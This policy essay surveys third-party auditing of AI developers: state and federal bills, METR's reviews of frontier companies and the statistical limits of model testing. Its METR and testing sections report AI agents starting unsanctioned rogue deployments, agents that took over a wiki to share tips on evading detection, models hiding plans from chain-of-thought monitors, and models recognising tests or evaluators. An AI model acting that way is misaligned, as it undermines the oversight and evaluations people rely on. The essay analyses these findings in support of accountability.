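Suppose an engineer runs a developer's biological-risk tests until March 2029 and then joins an audit firm. The firm cannot assign her to an audit of those tests until March 2030. She also cannot seek or accept a job with a developer while she is taking part in its audit. She can start negotiating the day after the audit ends, though an earlier draft would have made her wait 12 months. The change matters because developers can probably pay more than auditors.

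The law also prohibits audit firms from stopping employees who want to report suspected violations of the law to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, and from retaliating against those who do. Often only an employee could know that a firm had copied its conclusions from a template, as deepdelver alleged in the Delve affair.

Every audit report must state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This could reveal that a developer refused to let the auditor interview staff. However, the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep it for at least ten years.

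The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules as meeting its requirements on independence and the contents of reports. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement spares accounting firms a second set of rules, but it relies on the professional oversight that has struggled to catch template SOC 2 reports.

### Whether standards have to come first

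The Chamber and three other trade groups opposed AB 1405 in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it had no comprehensive standards for audit procedures or auditors' conduct. According to Citizen Portal's AI-generated hearing summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a Chamber representative called the register "premature" and warned that it would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality".

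Auditors will have to display their registration number in all advertising for covered audits. A customer may take the number as a sign of quality, even though the agency will state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

Supporters replied that the bill makes auditors accountable without requiring any audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that the state needs a baseline for who can credibly evaluate AI and what they should measure, and that the lack of one becomes harder to defend as AI grows more capable. Europe's experience partly supports this side. Late standards were one of the main reasons the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so a state that waits for complete standards may wait a long time. But auditors still need criteria to audit against, which a register does not provide.

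The timetable partly addresses the objection. The criteria for IVOs are due a year before registration becomes compulsory, but they apply only to auditors that want IVO status. Other registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only to the extent that appropriate ones exist.

The new register may also have few users at first. The committee found that, by July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems. Versions of at least four bills, including SB 53, had contained such a requirement. Two companion chatbot bills then before the legislature would have required yearly audits.

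Other states are considering similar schemes. Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study IVO licensing and recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill there in early 2027. TechNet, the industry group that also opposed the Illinois audits, cites an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut as evidence of a growing patchwork of state rules.

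### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would replace part of that patchwork with national rules. It defines a frontier model much as Illinois does and divides developers into three tiers.

Any company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A frontier developer is *large* if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and pay for an annual compliance audit. Only *very large* frontier developers need an IVO, and the thresholds for that category are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

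Coverage under the Illinois law depends only on revenue in a single calendar year, so the two laws would cover different companies. All four developers in the table have trained a frontier model.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Audit in Illinois? | Federal compliance audit? | Federal IVO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young laboratory | $60 million over 36 months | $1.2 billion | No | Yes | No |
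| Established software company | $700 million a year | $400 million | Yes | No | No |
| Well-funded laboratory | $1.3 billion a year | $15 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technology giant | $50 billion a year | $30 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The young laboratory earns about $20 million a year, far below Illinois's $500 million threshold, but has spent enough to meet the federal one. The software company earns well above the Illinois threshold but spends too little to meet the federal one.

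Spending is probably a better guide than revenue to how dangerous a company's models could be, because a laboratory can train a powerful model before it has many customers. But the bill puts a developer in the top tier only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds. The well-funded laboratory in the third row has spent one and a half times the amount needed for the top tier, but it is exempt from the IVO requirement because its three-year revenue of $3.9 billion is too low.

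A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

### Two kinds of outside check

The compliance audit, which checks whether a developer has kept to its own framework, closely follows the Illinois model. The auditor does not need an IVO licence.

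The FRONTIER Act improves on Illinois's law in two ways. It gives auditors access to a company's staff and systems as well as its documents, which settles whether an audit includes interviews. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frameworks. If specific enough, these could rule out the 20-question biology test that would probably pass in Illinois.

The IVO has a different job. It assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. It must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings before the government reads them. Much of the rest is a timetable:

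1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report. This partly addresses the problem that AI systems change faster than auditors report on them. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident.

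A licence applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a detailed plan of its methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO departs materially from its plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough. In the last case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, but the developer failed to act.

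According to Policy Gradients, a think-tank publication that supports the bill, each very large developer would choose its own IVO. The bill leaves most of the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It also makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence.

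Without some protection from liability, few firms would accept the work, since one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt an assessor whose fees were a tiny fraction of the damages. But the immunity also covers an IVO that was merely careless. Its main incentive to be careful would then be the threat of losing its licence, which depends on the Under Secretary noticing careless work.

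The bill handles a shortage of assessors better than the EU or Illinois does. Companies would not have to hire an IVO until at least one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, so the duty would not begin before any IVO was available. But if no applicant qualifies, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

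### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO judges whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

One natural reading is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the damage it would do. If *p* is the probability, *L* the loss and *B* the expected benefit, the model passes when

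*p* × *L* < *B*

Suppose a model is likely to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the IVO is worried about a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefits if the probability of catastrophe is 2% ($20 billion ÷ $1 trillion). If the IVO puts the probability at 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If it puts the probability at 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails.

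There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate that probability, and two competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. The IVO would have to rely on tests, arguments and judgment. It might find it easier to determine whether a safeguard works than whether the risk is below 2%.

The definition has other problems. A model with a 1.9% chance of causing the trillion-dollar disaster would pass, which many people would find intolerable. The developer and its customers might receive most of the $20 billion while strangers bore most of the risk, and the bill does not specify how to count benefits that go to different people. The bill also leaves out whether the developer could cheaply make the model safer. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk, a developer whose model already passed could argue that the test does not require it.

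Even so, the FRONTIER Act is unusual in trying to set a legal threshold for acceptable risk. Congress would set the test and a licensed third party would apply it, whereas the EU's AI Act and California's privacy rules let the company decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO finds that a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

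Suppose an IVO concludes on 1 March that a released model could soon help someone spread a dangerous virus. The IVO has until 4 March to refer the case. The Secretary serves a provisional order on 6 March, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem if there is time. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses by 20 April. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

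Penalties run up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose about six weeks of sales to a mistaken order, with only the department's own hearing as recourse.

The same section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could not use an unrelated law to avoid the hearings and deadlines.

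### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered jobs, education and research. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office shows how much the draft's frontier AI provisions differed from those in the bill the two introduced seven weeks later.

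| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an IVO | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Only very large frontier developers |
| Who licenses IVOs | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | The new Under Secretary |
| Deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None listed | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
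| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Yes | None |
| State laws it would override | Those specifically targeting AI model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long the override lasts | Three years | No end date |

The July version is tougher on the most dangerous cases, but fewer companies would need an IVO. The loss of whistleblower protection could also weaken the audits. An auditor may learn about a skipped test only because an engineer mentions it, and the engineer is more likely to mention it if the company cannot punish her.

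### The dispute over state laws

The override of state law (pre-emption) has caused much of the controversy. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the main targets of the override. States could still regulate organisations that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

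The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't preempt SB 813 and AB 1405, because it bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers, and the two California laws impose theirs on a state agency and on auditors. But if it preempted SB 53, California's auditors would lose one of the main laws they might have audited against.

Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A single audit is cheaper than several similar ones, and a federal department can probably hire more experts than a state emergency agency can.

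Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates objected. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

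The July bill addresses some of this by leaving most state AI laws alone. It also makes the override permanent, so any weakness in the federal rules matters more. The established software company in the table illustrates one such weakness. Illinois would require it to have an outside audit every year. The FRONTIER Act would not, and pre-emption would stop Illinois from enforcing its requirement, leaving the company with no outside audit.

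The bill would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but it sets no later start date for pre-emption, so state duties to follow a framework could end up to a year before the federal ones began. A company and a state could also disagree about whether the word "new" covers obligations already on the books. The sponsors plainly intend it to cover them, but a court would have to start from the text.

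### OpenAI's support and the bill's prospects

In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported the part of the bill that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

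The endorsement weakens the claim that such audits are unworkable, because OpenAI is one of the companies that would have to undergo them. But OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill, and a large developer has its own reasons to prefer one federal audit to a growing number of state ones.

Safety incidents had by then made the subject more urgent. Transparency Coalition says news of what it calls the "OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models, made the world aware that frontier models need safeguards. When Newsom signed the California laws, he mentioned "recent incidents" without naming them, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that news from that same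 week had shown that the most powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity".

These events probably affected the politics more than the wording of the laws. AB 1405 had its first Senate hearings in 2025, and the legislature finished work on SB 813 on 30 August 2026, after months of amendments that mostly weakened it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose model broke into another company's computers would have to report this within 72 hours if the developer had lost control of the model or if the break-in had reached a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. But a break-in that the developer's own staff had directed, and that did less than $1 billion in damage, might not count as a critical safety incident.

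Newsom called for national rules when he signed the state laws, so the disagreement is largely about what federal law should contain and whether states may go beyond it. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but thought the process might not be quick. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed six sponsors, three from each party, and no action since 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

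## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Illinois won't require its first audits of frontier developers until 2028, but some developers already let outsiders examine their models and safety work. The company and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator may see and publish, and how long the work will last.

Much of the public record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a donation-funded non-profit that tests frontier models. AI companies give it free access to their models. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, said METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its recent reviews look more like assurance, because a company makes a claim about risk and METR examines the evidence and publishes a conclusion.

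### Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. The company concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work, most of it reading documents and asking questions. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a critique of it by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests for harmful goals and deception.

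They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which researchers read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Without METR's question, Anthropic might have published a safety argument that relied on a wrong assumption.

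METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the final version listed 12, three of them significant. METR still disagreed mainly because it thought the model could be pursuing harmful goals "instinctively", without writing anything down, though it considered this unlikely.

METR's review had several limits. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into one model than another. To catch any misrepresentation, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but it had managed only one interview by publication. METR also could not publish the answers. A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication, though the company made no changes.

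### A month inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and explained how it used and monitored its agents. The findings apply only to the period from 16 February to 16 March.

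METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the risk to increase substantially within months, so this conclusion would soon be out of date.

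The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of their private information. METR would not disclose that a company had left, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and quit. Companies could also redact private information, and METR noted the redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

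METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims because it needed good relations with the companies. It could not firmly defend these claims, and they had little bearing on its assessment. For the same reason, it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

METR also tests controls by attacking them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities that an evaluator would probably have missed by only checking that a monitoring policy existed.

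### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published that May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the model's use. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

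METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A pass-or-fail verdict would not have shown why METR agreed, and readers might have taken its agreement as approval of the survey.

In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic on another point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

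### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of more capable AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access.
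2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards that limit the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with shared interests such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Outside evaluators come first because the other promises are hard to trust if nobody can check them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish findings without the company's editorial control.

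Outside evaluators would also report incidents. Nolan notes that OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents taking over a German programming wiki, making more than 15,000 edits and using it to share tips on evading detection. An outside evaluator working inside the company with a right to publish might have revealed this sooner.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team's six evaluators equipment and workspace. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

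Anthropic has started to carry out the proposal, but a few weeks of access is too little to show that the arrangement is permanent. METR's first long assessment inside the company began a month before the essay appeared, so some of the access came before the promise.

### What METR found at Anthropic

That assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

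METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate depends on the method. A calculation from Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but including other developers' models reduced this to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

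Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep competitors from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

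### Redaction, capture and authority

Amodei had reserved Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a proposal with such a clause has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei answers that Anthropic may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, remains wary because she expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

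The November reports support both sides. METR published its unflattering view that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But the stated reason for the redactions was commercial, as Edwards predicted, and the redactions removed much of the evidence another expert would need to challenge METR.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Details of how to train better models could speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow, and evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Financial auditors don't publish most of their evidence either, so readers have to rely on the auditor's competence and independence. The more METR's reports are redacted, the more its own competence and independence matter.

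Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo warns that evaluators who share an office with the staff and go to their Friday drinks may become reluctant to criticise them. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. METR's fifteen interviews were a clear improvement on the single interview in 2025, but closer contact also gives evaluators more chances to befriend the staff. Regularly replacing the evaluators might help, though it would mean losing people who have learned how the company works.

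SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before any evaluators worked inside the company. The newsletter quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

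Money is less of a problem for METR, which took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. By August 2026, it had also raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it is still vulnerable because it needs companies to give it access, and a company that dislikes its findings can invite a different evaluator next time.

Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That would greatly increase the supply of evaluators, but Accenture also sells help with deploying AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology.

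Six evaluators are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because a role with no counterpart "can't be audited". This is a demanding standard, and a team that examines one risk at a time needs fewer people than it requires.

SE Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers. METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a release. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, supports embedding but warns that it "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The federal FRONTIER Act would give an independent verification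 organisation more influence, because a referral from the organisation could lead to a government order.

A voluntary scheme also lets the company decide who may test its models. Three days before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

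### Graded levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels meant to show readers how much confidence a particular review deserves. They published the proposal alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit created by Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief.

To compare the levels, suppose a developer claims that its training never taught a model to hide its reasoning.

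| Level | What the assessor could do | What a favourable conclusion would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test the model from outside and read some internal documents | Nothing the assessor saw contradicts the claim, but the developer could be concealing something |
| 2 | Also interview the people who trained the model and repeat some of the developer's tests | The developer has probably not been negligent or cherry-picked its results, but could have committed a sophisticated fraud |
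| 3 | Examine any training record and the model itself | The developer would have found the truth very difficult to conceal |
| 4 | Check tamper-evident training records continuously and inspect without warning | Even a developer determined to deceive would probably have failed |

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* says that level 1 roughly matches current practice and describes level 4 as "treaty-grade". The third step of Amodei's plan might need assurance that strong, since rival governments would have little reason to trust claims made by one another's companies. Brundage and colleagues did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet.

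On this scale, METR's 2025 sabotage review was probably around level 1, because it involved one interview and no new tests of the model. The eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to level 2, but they addressed only one question, and an audit would cover the developer's safety and security claims more broadly. METR's 2025 review came out before the proposal, and the summary of METR's four-company report does not mention a level.

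In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage calls AVERI a think tank. It does not plan to build an auditing business, and he suggests that accounting and testing firms or new start-ups could do the audits. For now, the levels are a proposal for others to carry out. AVERI's funders include Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, and the insurer AIUC, which could gain if companies bought more outside checks.

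### What testing can't rule out

More access doesn't remove the limits of testing. Suppose an evaluator holds 10,000 test conversations with a model and it never gives dangerous instructions. By the formula for clean SOC 2 samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. To bring the upper bound down to one failure in 100 million uses, the evaluator would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

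Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. If one conversation in 1,000 took place in a language the evaluator never tried, and the model's safeguards always failed in that language, the model would fail 100,000 times in 100 million uses, more than three times the bound. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would contain about ten in that language and would almost certainly expose the problem.

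Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, because evaluators may put in less effort than a determined user would. METR thought Claude Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone built an expensive system around it, such as one that ran 1,000 attempts and chose the most common answer, but it did not think this made the model a sabotage risk.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR argued in its 2025 review that Opus 4 could have learned to detect tests without mentioning it in the chain of thought. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, even millions of clean results would be weak evidence of how it behaves with the public.

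Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, an August 2026 Transluce study, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. They report that when the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models could express less confidence about their own behaviour, be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and reason more often. The effects varied between models and between the people they recognised.

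An evaluator may therefore see behaviour that an ordinary customer would not, which could make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that trusts a famous researcher might help with a request that it would refuse from a stranger, and so look more dangerous, while a model that is more careful around experts would look safer.

Models may still recognise evaluators who hide their names. Some coding tools automatically give the model the user's email address, and Zhong and colleagues note that models can identify some authors from their writing style. The reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

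Chiodo's solution is to sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. A random sample of real conversations would also make the failure-rate calculation much more reliable. Steinhardt objects that this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen", which matters most for catastrophic risks, where one failure may be too many. Evaluators would also need to read users' conversations, which many users would not want.

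## What the cases verify and how they differ from cloud assurance

An assessor can verify that documents exist, that controls operate, that a system behaves as claimed, or that its remaining risk is acceptable. The table shows which of these each scheme covers. It omits California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate assessors but do not require any assessment.

| Scheme | Legal status | What it verifies | Criteria | Who appoints and pays the assessor | What the public sees | If the result is bad |
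|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Voluntary, but many contracts require it | Controls | AICPA's criteria and the company's own objectives | The company | At most a SOC 3 report | Lost sales |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Voluntary | Documents, controls | The standard; the company sets its own risk limits | The company | A certificate | No certificate |
| FedRAMP | Usually needed to sell to federal agencies | Controls; an agency then judges the risk | Federal controls or indicators | The provider | The authorisation | No authorisation |
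| New York City's hiring audits | In force | Behaviour (selection rates) | The city's formula, with no pass mark | The employer or vendor | Rates and ratios | No penalty under this law, but a possible discrimination suit |
| EU AI Act, internal control | From December 2027 | All four, by the provider itself | The Act; most standards are unfinished | No outside assessor | A declaration | The provider must fix the system before sale |
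| EU AI Act, notified body | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Documents, controls, behaviour | The Act; most standards are unfinished | Usually the provider | A declaration and the assessor's number | No certificate, so no sale |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Repealed before it took effect | Documents, by the company itself | A list in the act | No outside assessor | Nothing | Possible action by the attorney general |
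| California's privacy rules | In force | Documents and risk, by the business itself | Benefits against privacy risks, with no scale | No outside assessor | Nothing | The business is meant to restrict or drop the activity |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | Controls, behaviour | AIUC's own standard | The vendor | A certificate | No certificate or insurance |
| METR's reviews | Voluntary | Controls, behaviour, the company's case that risk is low | Varies by review | The company invites METR; donors fund it | Conclusions, with redactions | Public criticism |
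| Illinois's frontier audits | From 2028 | Documents, controls | The developer's own framework | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | A bill | Controls, behaviour, risk | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer chooses a licensed IVO | A summary and a redacted report | A possible order to suspend the model |
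| EU Digital Services Act audits | In force | Mostly documents and controls | The Act, often as the platform interprets it | The platform | A redacted report | Recommendations, and possible action by the Commission |

The company under assessment nearly always chooses the assessor and pays the bill. METR takes no fee but still needs an invitation.

Precise criteria also tend to be narrow in scope. Two auditors who apply New York's formula to the same data should get the same ratio, but that ratio is weak evidence of whether the tool is fair. Illinois's audit covers a much larger subject, catastrophes, but the developer writes most of the criteria.

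Few of these schemes let an outsider decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under FedRAMP the customer decides, and the FRONTIER Act would have a licensed assessor decide. The Digital Services Act comes close to requiring auditors to make this judgment, but most of them have avoided making it.

### Where the comparison with SOC 2 works

Suppose a company sells schools an AI tutor built on a language model it rents from a developer. A SOC 2 auditor would already know how to check much of what the schools want verified.

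The company says only three engineers can edit the instructions that tell the tutor how to treat children, so the auditor checks which accounts have edit access. The auditor also samples the test and approval records for the past year's updates. If the tutor once told a pupil how to make chlorine gas, the auditor can find out whether staff logged the complaint, fixed the fault and told the school within the time they promised. The auditor can also check meeting minutes to see whether the executive responsible for safety discussed the incident.

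These questions have fairly definite answers that don't vary by school, so one report can serve all schools. Much of the Illinois audit covers questions like these.

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* goes further and argues that accountants' existing framework suits AI in general. An assurance engagement can cover a hiring algorithm's decisions just as it can cover a company's finances. BABL AI sells AI audits, but it is right that nothing in the accountants' definition of assurance excludes AI. Most of the difficulty is in supplying "the right content", which the rest of the title says the field needs.

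### Where it breaks down

People agree that a former employee should not have a working login, but they don't agree on whether a tutor's answer about eating disorders is suitable for a ten-year-old. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) finds little agreement even on which AI risks matter most or how they might arise.

The tutor's behaviour also depends on what pupils type. Unlike a closed account, which stays closed however someone asks to use it, the tutor might refuse a dangerous request in English and grant it in Welsh. Records of past approvals would not reveal this, and tests might miss it too.

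When the developer updates the rented model, the tutor changes even though its maker has done nothing, so the last audit may no longer apply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compliance auditing's origins in financial reporting and IT controls, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow unless someone changes it.

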